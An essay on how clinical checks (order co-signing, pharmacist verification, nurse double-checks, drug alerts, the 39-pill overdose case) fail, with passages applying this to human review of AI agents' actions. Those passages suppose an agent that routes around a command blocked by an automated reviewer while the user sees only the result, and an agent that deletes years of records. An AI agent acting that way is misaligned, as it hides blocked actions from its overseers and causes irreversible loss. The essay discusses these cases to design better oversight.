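Residents place far more orders. Parajuli, Ali and colleagues (*Residents or Consultants*, 2020) counted the orders for 90 patients on the internal medicine service of an Orlando hospital during one week in July 2017. Residents placed 6,270 of the 6,471 orders, or about 70 per patient. At 30 seconds each, co-signing the residents' orders would take attendings about 52 hours.

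Few of those orders would contain an obvious mistake. *Medication Errors as a Marker of Resident Competency* found 1,214 recorded errors in 1,164,663 orders by 95 surgical residents over four years, or about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the Orlando attendings would find about six recorded errors in their 52 hours of reading. The chief residents in Paris found something to correct in one in five orders, so they had much more reason to keep looking.

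The real gap between students and residents is probably smaller than the difference between these two rates. A recorded error is one that somebody noticed and reported, whereas the Paris figure includes every adjustment a supervisor made. A resident's order could easily have a slightly unsuitable dose that nobody ever reports. Still, a hospital that wants attendings to review orders carefully would have to choose which ones. Seniority alone doesn't seem to be a good basis, since the surgical figures give about 1.1 recorded errors per 1,000 orders for first-year residents and 0.9 for fifth-year residents.

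### Closer supervision on ward rounds

If co-signing is too brief to catch many errors, an attending who spends the morning with the team might catch more. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, tested this over nine months in a large American teaching hospital. Each of 22 attendings worked under two arrangements, in random order. Under closer supervision, they joined the residents' rounds on patients already in hospital. Under standard supervision, they did not join those rounds but were available. PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (2019) adds that attendings directly supervised the care of new patients under both arrangements, and under standard supervision discussed existing patients with the team later in the day.

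| | Standard supervision | Attending joins rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Time interns spent speaking on rounds | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| Senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

The error rate was 15 percent lower when attendings joined the rounds, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). The trial included 1,259 patients, and its margins of error are wide enough to allow for either a worthwhile benefit or none. This doesn't show that supervision is useless, especially since both groups had some. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarised the trial, points out that it took place at a single centre with a programme that emphasises residents' independence.

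The attendings all rated the care highly when they joined the rounds, but the measured improvement was uncertain, so their opinions are a poor guide to whether their presence helped. A supervisor who feels that co-signing keeps patients safe could be similarly mistaken.

Finn and colleagues tested an attending's presence on rounds, not co-signatures, and the two could catch different errors. An attending on a round hears the reasoning and can see the patient, so is more likely to notice that a treatment is wrong. A typing error in the dose might never come up in conversation but would be visible in a list of orders. Still, hours of the same doctor's presence had no clear effect in the trial, which makes it harder to believe that a quick signature prevents many errors.

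### The person who decides may not see the warning

Order entry software generally shows its alerts to whoever is typing. In Orlando this was nearly always a resident, and specialists were expected to recommend routine treatments in their notes for the residents to order. If a recommended drug interacts with something the patient already takes, the alert goes to the resident, not to the specialist who chose the drug. The same can happen on a ward round when an attending decides and a resident types. The resident would have to interrupt a more senior colleague to pass the warning on. This may be hard, since interns in the trial by Finn and colleagues spoke less when an attending joined the rounds, although Finn and colleagues did not measure whether the interns withheld warnings.

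A co-signature could fix this if the software showed the supervisor the alert and the resident's response, much as the countersigning physicians in the study by Kazemi and colleagues saw the dose warnings. If the co-signing screen lists only the finished orders, the supervisor can't tell from it that there was an alert.

Strong Memorial Hospital doesn't let physicians order a drug verbally through a nurse if the patient has a recorded allergy to it. The written order must also explain, or refer to an explanation of, why the physician is prescribing the drug anyway, so the physician who takes the risk has to deal with the allergy personally.

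### Is a late signature still useful?

A hospital association that opposed dropping the 48-hour deadline told CMS that having a deadline holds the prescriber accountable for the order, confirms that staff took it down and carried it out correctly, and documents that the physician looked at the record. The argument about staff is the most persuasive, because a physician who finds an unfamiliar verbal order in their inbox can report that they never gave it, and the hospital can then find out what went wrong.

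The argument about accountability depends on who signs. According to ACGME, the attending is already ultimately responsible for the patient's care, so co-signing a resident's order mostly adds a record and little responsibility. A colleague who signs for an absent prescriber does take on new responsibility. The argument about documentation holds only if the physician reads the order before signing.

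A late signature can sometimes limit harm too. If a resident orders an antibiotic at too high a dose, three times a day for a week, an attending who notices the error after 24 hours can still prevent 18 of the 21 wrong doses. After 21 days, all of them will have been given. For a single injection or a completed scan, even an hour may be too late.

Trainees can also learn from late review, but only if they hear about the corrections. Wack and colleagues found no clear effect on learning, even though supervisors in their trial discussed the orders with the students. Test scores rose by 13.5 points out of 176 among students who entered orders and by 11.1 among those who had ordinary bedside teaching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 36 students and three-month placements, the trial could have missed a real benefit, and the students valued the reviews.

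Radiology departments have a more demanding form of late review. Residents often read scans overnight, and emergency doctors act on their reports before an attending examines the same images in the morning. Because the attending examines the images instead of just signing the report, they can form an independent opinion and notice a fracture that the report leaves out. The review may come too late for the first treatment decision, but the hospital can still call the patient back.

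Standing orders move most of the review earlier. Under guidance from CMS (2013), a nurse may start certain treatments without a specific order from a physician if the patient meets the criteria in an approved protocol. The hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve each protocol in advance and review it regularly, including whether it has led to preventable harm. A physician authenticates each use afterwards, except for flu and pneumococcal vaccines, and must be able to change, cancel or refuse an order that the patient did not need. The physician who signs afterwards therefore checks only whether this patient was suitable for a treatment the hospital has already reviewed.

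### Signing off a day of an agent's actions

A user who approves an agent's whole day at once is much like an attending with a full co-signing inbox. Suppose the agent takes 400 actions a day and one in 1,000 is a mistake. Reading the log at ten seconds an entry would take more than an hour, and the user would come across a mistake about every two and a half days. Most people would soon start to skim. If the agent deletes seven years of customer records, even a careful reader will find the entry only after the records are gone.

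The evening signature is more useful for actions whose consequences are still unfolding, such as a recurring payment, a scheduled email or a changed access setting. The log should list these first because the user can still stop them, just as an attending can stop the remaining doses of an antibiotic.

The user also needs to see any warnings. When an automated reviewer blocks a command and the agent finds another way to do the job, the agent receives the warning, but the user may see only the successful result. The log should show the blocked command next to the one that ran. For high-risk cases, the builder could follow the allergy rule at Strong Memorial and require the user to respond to the warning before the agent continues.

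For routine work, the user could approve a rule in advance, much as a hospital approves a standing order. The rule might allow the agent to archive, but not delete, any customer record that has been inactive for a period the user chooses. The daily log would show how many records the agent archived and which cases fitted the rule poorly. The user should be able to reject a single entry without rejecting the whole day's work. A rejection should lead to a change in the rule or the agent's instructions, or the agent may repeat the mistake the next morning.

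If the user never opens the log, the software should leave the day's actions marked as unreviewed. If the user clicks "approve all" without opening any entries, the software should record both facts.

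## Does a second, independent check catch what the first one missed?

If one reviewer misses too many errors, adding a second may help. Suppose the first reviewer catches 60 of 100 harmful actions, so 40 get through. If the second also catches 60 percent of the actions they receive, they stop 24 of those 40, and 16 get past both.

This assumes that the second reviewer catches errors the first one missed at the same rate as errors in general. That might not hold for several reasons, and the table shows how much each would weaken the second check.

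| Out of 100 harmful actions | First check stops | Second check stops | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each check catches 60% of whatever it receives | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Both reviewers find the same errors hard | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Second reviewer trusts the first and catches only 20% | 60 | 8 | 32 |
| The same, but the first reviewer also relaxes | 45 | 11 | 44 |

In the second row, half of the errors are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer catches 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. That is still 60 percent overall, but 35 of the 40 errors that reach the second reviewer are hard. Even two reviewers who have never communicated would therefore miss more errors than the simple arithmetic suggests, unless they find different errors hard.

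In the last row, the first reviewer is less careful because someone else will check afterwards. The pair then misses 44 harmful actions, more than the 40 that one careful reviewer would miss. False stops also add up, so two checkpoints that each stop 5 percent of acceptable actions will together stop nearly 10 percent.

### What pharmacists intercept

Pharmacists have different training from prescribers and review the patient's record separately, so their verification should be one of the better second checks. Over six weeks of verifying inpatient orders, pharmacists at 11 hospitals intercepted 7,187 prescribing errors, or 39 for every 1,000 days that patients spent in hospital (Barsegyan, Cabri and colleagues, 2021, *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors*).

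The researchers also rated how much harm each error could have done, and physicians validated the ratings. They judged that 46.6 percent of the errors could have had serious consequences and that 175 could have been life-threatening. That is two or three potentially life-threatening errors per hospital per week that the prescriber had not caught.

As with the students' orders in Paris, nobody counted the errors that got through, so these figures don't give a catch rate. Some of the intercepted errors might have been caught later anyway, for example by a nurse who questioned the dose.

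Pharmacists seem to catch fewer errors when they are busy. At an 880-bed teaching hospital in north-west England, pharmacists found errors in 10.5 percent of 33,012 new drug orders. On the busiest days their rate of finding errors was 40 percent lower than at other times, and it fell by about 1.9 percent for every additional chart checked. Doctors are unlikely to make fewer errors on busy days, so more errors probably reached the wards.

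### Does a busy pharmacist check each order less well?

The Houston study *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* looked at errors let through by 50 pharmacists, who verified 1,887,751 orders between July 2011 and June 2012. The hospital's voluntary reporting system received 92 reports of errors linked to them. Pharmacy Times gives rates of 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400.

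Even with the same care, a pharmacist who verifies twice as many orders will make about twice as many mistakes in a shift. The Houston figures don't settle whether the risk per order rises too, which is what matters for staffing.

At about 150 orders per shift, 2.58 errors per 100 shifts is roughly 17 errors per 100,000 orders, but the study's overall rate was 4.87. The figures probably differ because a "shift" here means the whole pharmacy's shift, with several pharmacists working. Three shifts a day make 1,095 a year, and 92 reports over 1,095 shifts is 8.4 per 100, which fits the published rates. The number of orders in a shift therefore depends on how many pharmacists were on duty, and the published rates don't show how many that was for each workload group.

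If staffing was the same throughout, orders roughly doubled from the first group to the second while errors more than tripled, so the risk per order rose by about 60 percent. The risk per order may not have risen between the second and third groups. If busier shifts also had more pharmacists, even the first increase could disappear. The English results are better evidence that each order gets a weaker check on a busy day, because they measure errors found as a share of orders.

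Voluntary reports can't show how safe verification was overall, although Kevin Garey, one of the Houston researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the study showed it was "remarkably safe." If a tenth of the Houston orders contained an error, as in England, and the pharmacists missed only one in a hundred of those errors, they would have let through nearly 1,900 in the year, about 20 times the number reported.

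Staff can report only the errors they notice. Duplicate orders for pneumococcal vaccine made up 13 percent of the reports, a larger share than any other drug, perhaps because a duplicate is easy to recognise afterwards. Staff on the busiest shifts may also have had the least time to file reports. If so, actual errors rose more steeply with workload than reported errors did.

Surveys also miss errors that respondents never learned about. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a third of Nebraska pharmacists said they had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months, but that figure leaves out pharmacists who were involved in errors without knowing it.

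The checks are short. In screen recordings of 90 order reviews at one academic medical centre, reviewers spent an average of 8 seconds on simple drug orders, 24 seconds on moderately complex ones and 19 seconds on the most complex. The times varied so widely that the main analysis found no reliable difference between the groups. Eight seconds is enough to notice an unusual dose of a familiar drug, but hardly enough to read through a patient's record.

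At those speeds, 400 orders would take less than two hours of a shift. The strain on a busy pharmacist must therefore come partly from other duties and interruptions, and letting software clear the simplest orders would free less time than one might expect from how many there are.

### Two nurses and one syringe

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before one of them gives the dose. The second nurse's check can be independent or primed. Suppose the order is for 75 milligrams and the vial contains 100 milligrams in 4 millilitres. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order, calculates that the dose is 3 millilitres, and only then looks at the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "I've got 3.5 millilitres, is that right?" The second nurse then has an answer in mind before calculating the dose, and has to contradict a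 colleague to correct the mistake.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital and recorded which kind of double-check they did. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's record without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

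| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a completed double-check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Odds of an error with a double-check, relative to without | 0.89 (range 0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (range 0.54 to 0.95) |

Of the 3,332 required checks that nurses completed, 36 were independent and 3,296 were primed. A manager who audited only whether a second nurse had taken part would have found excellent compliance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, likewise note that research in this field often measures whether staff documented a second check but includes little about how they did it.

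Westbrook and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that primed checks brought no benefit over single checks. The range of plausible results runs from 35 percent lower odds of an error to 21 percent higher, and the comparison group was small, because only 231 of the doses that required a double-check went without a complete one. The study also included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

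The optional checks look more promising than the required ones, but the ranges for the two groups overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because nurses involved a colleague when something seemed odd, giving them both a specific doubt to resolve. But nurses may also have asked for a check when the ward was quiet and a colleague was free, and errors may be rarer at those times anyway.

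Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. A hospital spending that much time would want clear evidence of benefit, and there is little. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. None of the studies measured harm to patients.

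The largest trial in the review took place in an Australian geriatric unit and covered 129,234 doses, mostly of ordinary ward drugs. Staff recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without, so double-checking prevented about one recorded error per 1,160 doses. If each check took as long as on the children's wards, nurses would spend about 124 hours to prevent one error. The real figure was probably lower, since tablets are quicker to check and the trial relied partly on voluntary reports, which miss errors. But Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 4 percent of administration errors cause harm, so preventing one harmful error would take at least 25 times as long.

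In another trial from the review, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient, and the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Nurses caught the wrong dose 9 percent of the time with a single check and 33 percent with a double-check. They caught the wrong drug 54 percent of the time with a single check and 100 percent with a double-check.

The double-checking pairs missed two thirds of the wrong doses. They still did better than expected, since two independent nurses who each caught 9 percent of dose errors would together catch about 17 percent. One reason could be the choice of drugs. The double-check group was giving insulin and the single-check group a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the rules are. The trial was also small enough for chance to play a large part.

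*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports a worse result under time pressure. When nurses did the double-check, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs could still have been corrected, and they caught none of them. In 14 cases they reviewed the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake.

Nurses may also skip the step where a second check would be most useful. Redoing a colleague's calculation is much harder than confirming the name on a wristband. In a British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of the 15 steps of a double-check for at least 90 percent of doses, but double-checked the dose calculation for only 30 percent.

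The reasons are mostly practical. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague, and a belief that the check isn't necessary. Koyama and colleagues add that junior nurses may not correct senior ones, and that each nurse may leave the responsibility to the other. If each nurse relies on the other, both checks would be weaker at once, as in the last row of the table at the start.

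The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should go on using independent double-checks judiciously despite such findings. This is a fair reply, since the studies have hardly tested independent checks. But it doesn't justify requiring double-checks for thousands of doses, because nearly all the checks done under such a rule on the Australian wards were primed. A hospital that wants independent checks probably has to reserve them for a few dangerous drugs and give the second nurse the time and space to do the calculation alone.

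Having someone from a different profession do the second check may also help. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and syringes, while physicians were more likely to notice a documented allergy. Only 55 percent of participants found the allergy, so a reviewer from another profession might catch many of the misses.

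### Showing the reviewer an AI's answer

An AI model could replace the second nurse or pharmacist, which would remove the risk of the checker deferring to a senior colleague. But seeing the software's answer can influence a person's judgment just as hearing a colleague's can, so designers have to decide when to show it.

In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of giving AI assistance to 50 American pharmacists. The pharmacists looked at photographs of dispensed pills and accepted or rejected each one as a match for a reference image. In one block of 100 trials, they could see the AI's assessment from the start. In another, they answered first and saw a prompt to confirm or change their response only if the AI disagreed.

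The second arrangement protects the pharmacist's first judgment from the AI's influence, and the AI challenges the pharmacist only when one of them is wrong. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right 79 percent of the time, well below its usual 98.5 percent. A pharmacist who made no mistakes would therefore have faced 21 challenges in 100 trials, all of them unfounded. In general, the more accurate the pharmacist, the larger the share of challenges that are the AI's mistakes.

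After each trial, the pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. A false challenge to a correct answer reduced trust by only about 2 points more than the same mistake shown from the start. The main outcome was trust, so the study doesn't show which arrangement led pharmacists to catch more wrong pills.

Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on accuracy, with conflicting results. Physicians diagnosed cases more accurately when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings first, because they rarely changed their minds when the findings came second. An independent first judgment is of little use if the reviewer then ignores the second one. A workable procedure also needs a way to settle disagreements, such as showing the pharmacist which feature of the pill does not match or bringing in a third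 person.

Another option is to show how confident the AI is. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eye movements of 30 pharmacists as each verified 200 fills, half of them with AI help. Some pharmacists saw only which features the AI marked as matching, while others also saw a chart of how much its predictions varied.

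With AI help, the pharmacists directed 19 to 26 percent of their glances at the AI's output, but they looked at the dispensed pills no less often. They spent longer on the original images when the AI was wrong and when the software displayed its uncertainty. This is encouraging, because pharmacists who had left the decision to the AI would have had little reason to look longer at the pills. The extra time is a drawback, however, and eye movements can't show whether the pharmacists made better decisions.

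In both experiments, about a quarter of the fills were wrong. Tsai and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.4 dispensing errors per 100 prescriptions in community pharmacies, so the participants encountered errors about ten times as often as they would at work. They may have been more alert as a result.

### Thirty-nine pills

In 2013 a hospital with most of these safeguards gave a 16-year-old patient 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one (*Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care*, University of California, San Francisco, 2015). Robert Wachter, who headed the university's medical service, interviewed the people involved and described the case in *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (Lean Blog, 2015).

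The boy had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one pill of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. The doctor meant to continue this dose but entered it while the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram instead of milligrams, so the software multiplied it by the boy's weight. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* gives the result as 38.5 doses, which the pharmacy supplied as 39 pills.

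The doctor received an alert and ignored it. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that staff saw the number they expected and missed the wrong unit. The number was correct, and it was the part of the order the doctor had thought about.

The pharmacist also received an alert and ignored it. Four pharmacists were working in a space the size of a camper van, and alerts appeared for nearly every drug, so the pharmacist had learned to pay them little attention. Wachter's interviewer, who had read his book on the case, recalled the pharmacist reasoning that the doctor was known to be good, so the dose might be deliberate, as part of a research protocol.

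The order then went to a $7 million dispensing robot, which filled any order that the pharmacist had approved. In earlier years, Wachter says, a technician would have started pouring pills from a jar, realised halfway through that something was wrong, and asked the pharmacist. No one had designed the technician's job as a dose check, so it would have been easy to overlook that replacing the technician with a robot removed a check.

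The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was on an unfamiliar ward. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed high to her, but the head nurse was busy and she decided not to ask. She also wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she expected the barcode scanner to flag the order if it was wrong.

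But the scanner only compared the pills with the order. Wachter says the barcode's job at this stage is "to defend the order". After the nurse scanned the first pill, the scanner showed that the order required 38 more, and she took this as confirmation of the dose.

| Stage | What the reviewer or machine took as settled | What the earlier stages had actually established |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The familiar number on the screen meant the usual dose | Nothing yet; the unit was wrong |
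| Pharmacist | The doctor had chosen the dose deliberately | The doctor had intended the number, but not the unit |
| Robot | An approved order was correct | The pharmacist had dismissed the alert |
| Nurse | The doctor and pharmacist had checked the dose, and the scanner would check it again | Neither had checked it properly, and the scanner could not |
| Scanner | The order was correct | The order had passed every earlier stage |

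The boy swallowed all the pills, which had filled half a cup. He later felt anxious, confused and numb all over, then had a major seizure. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

If five independent checks had each had an even chance of catching the overdose, all five would have missed it one time in 32. But the robot and the scanner could not catch it, because nobody had built them to judge a dose. The other three checks were people, and two of them, the pharmacist and the nurse, gave weight to what had happened before the order reached them. The nurse had the most obvious sign of an error, a pile of 39 pills, but she also had the most approvals to weigh against her doubts.

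We can't tell from the case how often this happens. Wachter chose it because it was so striking, and overdoses that nurses prevent are rarely written about at such length. Pharmacists in the 11-hospital study intercepted thousands of errors, so later reviewers often do speak up. But the case does show in detail how trust can build up along a chain of reviewers until each approval rests largely on the one before it.

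### Giving an agent's second reviewer something different to check

A builder could easily recreate this chain for an agent. When the agent proposes to delete every customer record older than seven years, an automated reviewer might allow the command, the user might approve it, and a separate component might confirm that it matches the approved version. Like the barcode scanner, that last check would stop a command that was changed after approval, but it would let through one that was approved with the wrong cut-off.

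A user who sees "passed safety review" on the prompt is in much the same position as the nurse. The prompt should show what the automated reviewer examined and what it left unresolved, for example that the user did ask for a deletion but nobody has confirmed the seven-year limit.

Before showing the details, the software could also get an independent estimate from the user by asking how many records they expect to lose. If the user says about 2,000 and the command matches 40,000, the software should hold the command until the user has explained the difference. This is like the second nurse working out 3 millilitres before looking at the syringe. The software should ask only before rare and damaging actions, because a question that comes up all day would soon become as routine as the checks on the Australian wards.

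Automated reviewers need independence too. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, the two are likely to miss the same errors, even if the builder hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer. A different model might help, and so would a fixed rule, such as a limit on the number of rows that one command can delete. The technician with the jar provided a check like this by accident. The rule should apply even when every earlier reviewer has approved the command.

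## Why are most alerts overridden, and when is an override a mistake?

In the case of the 39 pills, a doctor and a pharmacist each dismissed an alert that was right. But most of the alerts they saw were probably wrong, and dismissing those was good practice. An override is a mistake if the alert was right about the patient and the clinician had no good reason to go ahead anyway. So we can't tell from the number of overrides alone how many were mistakes.

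### How often clinicians override alerts

The best-known figures come from a 2006 review of 17 papers, reprinted in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009). Clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug alerts. Serious overdose warnings were an exception, with clinicians at one hospital overriding 27 percent of them, compared with 93 percent of warnings about minor drug interactions.

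Recent override rates are at or above the top of the range. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a 98 percent override rate for 850,672 medication alerts in the same year. Pharmacists saw the largest share of those alerts.

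Hospitals use different alerts, so studies that follow the same hospitals over time are better evidence of rising override rates than comparisons between hospitals. *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2016) reports that overrides of common allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a steeper rise elsewhere, from 68.6 percent in 2001 to 81.2 percent in 2006.

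The rate also depends on how researchers count. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that physicians in a Seoul emergency department overrode 63.8 percent of alerts, according to the software's log. Park, Chae and colleagues later read patients' records in the same department for *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022). They also counted an override if the physician dropped an order after an alert and placed it again within 48 hours. The log listed 182 of their alerts as heeded, but at least 155 of these were overrides by their count. Their overall rate was 92.9 percent, partly because they had deliberately chosen 20 alerts that physicians often override.

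### How many overrides were appropriate

Researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate by asking pharmacists or physicians to compare it with treatment guidelines and the patient's record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which included such judgments. The ranges below come from the individual results in that review, and some differ from the ranges in its summary.

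| What the alert warns about | Studies with a separate rating | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 7 | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 2 | 82–98% |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 2 | 57–83% |
| Dose | 3 | 44–89% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 8 | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 4 | 12–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 2 | 14–57% |

Clinicians were usually right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. Overrides of kidney alerts look more worrying, since three of the four studies judged fewer than a third of them appropriate.

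The range for drug interactions is too wide to support any general conclusion. Both extremes, 0 and 84 percent, come from intensive care units. The studies probably covered different alerts or used different standards, since it seems unlikely that clinicians in one unit were always wrong and those in the other nearly always right. For example, one panel might accept "will monitor" as a good reason, while another looks for the blood test that should have followed. Reviewers within each study generally agreed closely, but this only shows that they applied their own standard consistently.

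Most overrides don't lead to harm. In three studies that van der Sijs describes, between 2.3 and 6 percent of overridden alerts were followed by an adverse event, such as a drug reaction. Of the two studies that also assessed whether the events were preventable, one found preventable events after 0.8 percent of overrides and the other found none. But Masud and colleagues cite an intensive care study that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

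### Why most alerts are wrong

Even a fairly accurate alert will usually be wrong if harmful orders are rare. The share of alerts that are right depends on the base rate, the catch rate and the false-stop rate:

share right = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-stop rate)]

The numerator is the share of all orders that are harmful and trigger the alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but trigger it.

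Suppose clinicians place 1,000 orders, of which 5 are harmful. The alert fires on 90 percent of the harmful orders (4.5 on average) and 10 percent of the 995 harmless ones (99.5). Of these 104 alerts, about 4 percent are for harmful orders. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would override the other 96 percent.

The alert is still useful, because an order that triggers it is nearly nine times as likely to be harmful as the average order. But harmless orders outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so a modest false-stop rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. The table shows the effect of changing one number in the example.

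| Change to the example | Alerts per 1,000 orders | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 4% |
| Catch rate rises from 90% to 100% | 105 | 5% |
| False-stop rate falls from 10% to 5% | 54 | 8% |
| False-stop rate falls from 10% to 1% | 14 | 31% |
| 50 orders are harmful instead of 5 | 140 | 32% |

Catching every harmful order barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. Reducing false alarms raises it much more, as does using the alert only where mistakes are common. For example, a kidney-dose alert could fire only for patients whose latest blood test shows poor kidney function.

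A clinician with very poor judgment can also have a 96 percent override rate. Over 10,000 orders, the original alert would fire 1,040 times and be right 45 times. A clinician who reads every alert, accepts the 45 correct ones and overrides the rest has the same override rate as one who reads none and accepts 45 at random. Only about two of the alerts accepted at random would be correct, so the second clinician would let through about 43 harmful orders that the alert had flagged.

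The physicians in Seoul fell between these two. Park and colleagues judged that only 28 of the 382 alerts they examined were right (7.3 percent). The physicians responded appropriately to 92.4 percent of the alerts, but they overrode 15 of the 28 that were right. They would have scored slightly higher, at 92.7 percent, if they had overridden every alert, including all 28 that were right. Such an overall score is a poor measure of safety because it counts a missed overdose and a needless change of dose as equally bad.

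Still, these physicians could tell correct alerts from incorrect ones to some extent. About half of the alerts they heeded were correct (13 of 27), compared with 4 percent of those they overrode (15 of 355). The exact figures are uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed at first about whether a response was appropriate. In an older study of kidney-dose alerts described by van der Sijs, physicians were likewise less likely to override correct alerts, but they still mistakenly overrode 48 percent of them, compared with 68 percent of all alerts.

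*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* found that 55 percent of surveyed physicians admitted dismissing alerts unread, although 76 percent found alerts helpful. If 96 percent of alerts are wrong, dismissing one unread will nearly always turn out well for the patient, but the patient gets no protection when the dismissed alert is right.

### Too many alerts, or the same one too often?

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, where clinicians get so many alerts at once that they can't pick out the important ones. The other is desensitization, where clinicians respond less and less to an alert as they see it repeatedly over weeks or months. A hospital could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, whereas desensitization might call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

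*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for signs of both in about 1.6 million messages sent to 112 primary care clinicians between January 2010 and June 2013, at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Roughly 1.3 million were reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination or a diabetes test, and the rest were alerts about drug allergies and interactions. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

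Clinicians who got more reminders per visit were less likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance fell by a relative 30 percent for each extra reminder, so a clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would accept 14 percent at four and about 10 percent at five. The average number accepted per visit would drop from 0.60 to 0.56 and then 0.49. If the extra reminders caused the fall, adding one to an already crowded visit could reduce the total recommended care that clinicians provide in response.

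Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats of this kind. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9 percent of its repeats.

Another possible reason for this, besides fatigue, is that a clinician who has already decided that a drug is suitable for a patient has little reason to reconsider at every renewal. Isaac, Weissman and Davis's *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 97 percent lower if the patient had previously received the drug. Ancker and colleagues did not review whether individual overrides were appropriate, so their data can't show whether clinicians were tired or had already made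 up their minds. They cite a smaller study in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time, which is more direct evidence that overload leads to mistakes.

Some of the New York results don't fit a simple overload theory. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients differed in some way the researchers had not measured. The study supports cutting repeats and clutter. But it compared clinicians as they normally worked, without assigning them different numbers of alerts, so the 30 percent figure may not predict what would happen if a hospital removed one reminder.

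To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders. If clinicians tire of a reminder as it becomes familiar, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere late in the season. Two others rose slowly before falling, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been desensitized to reminders in general before the new ones arrived.

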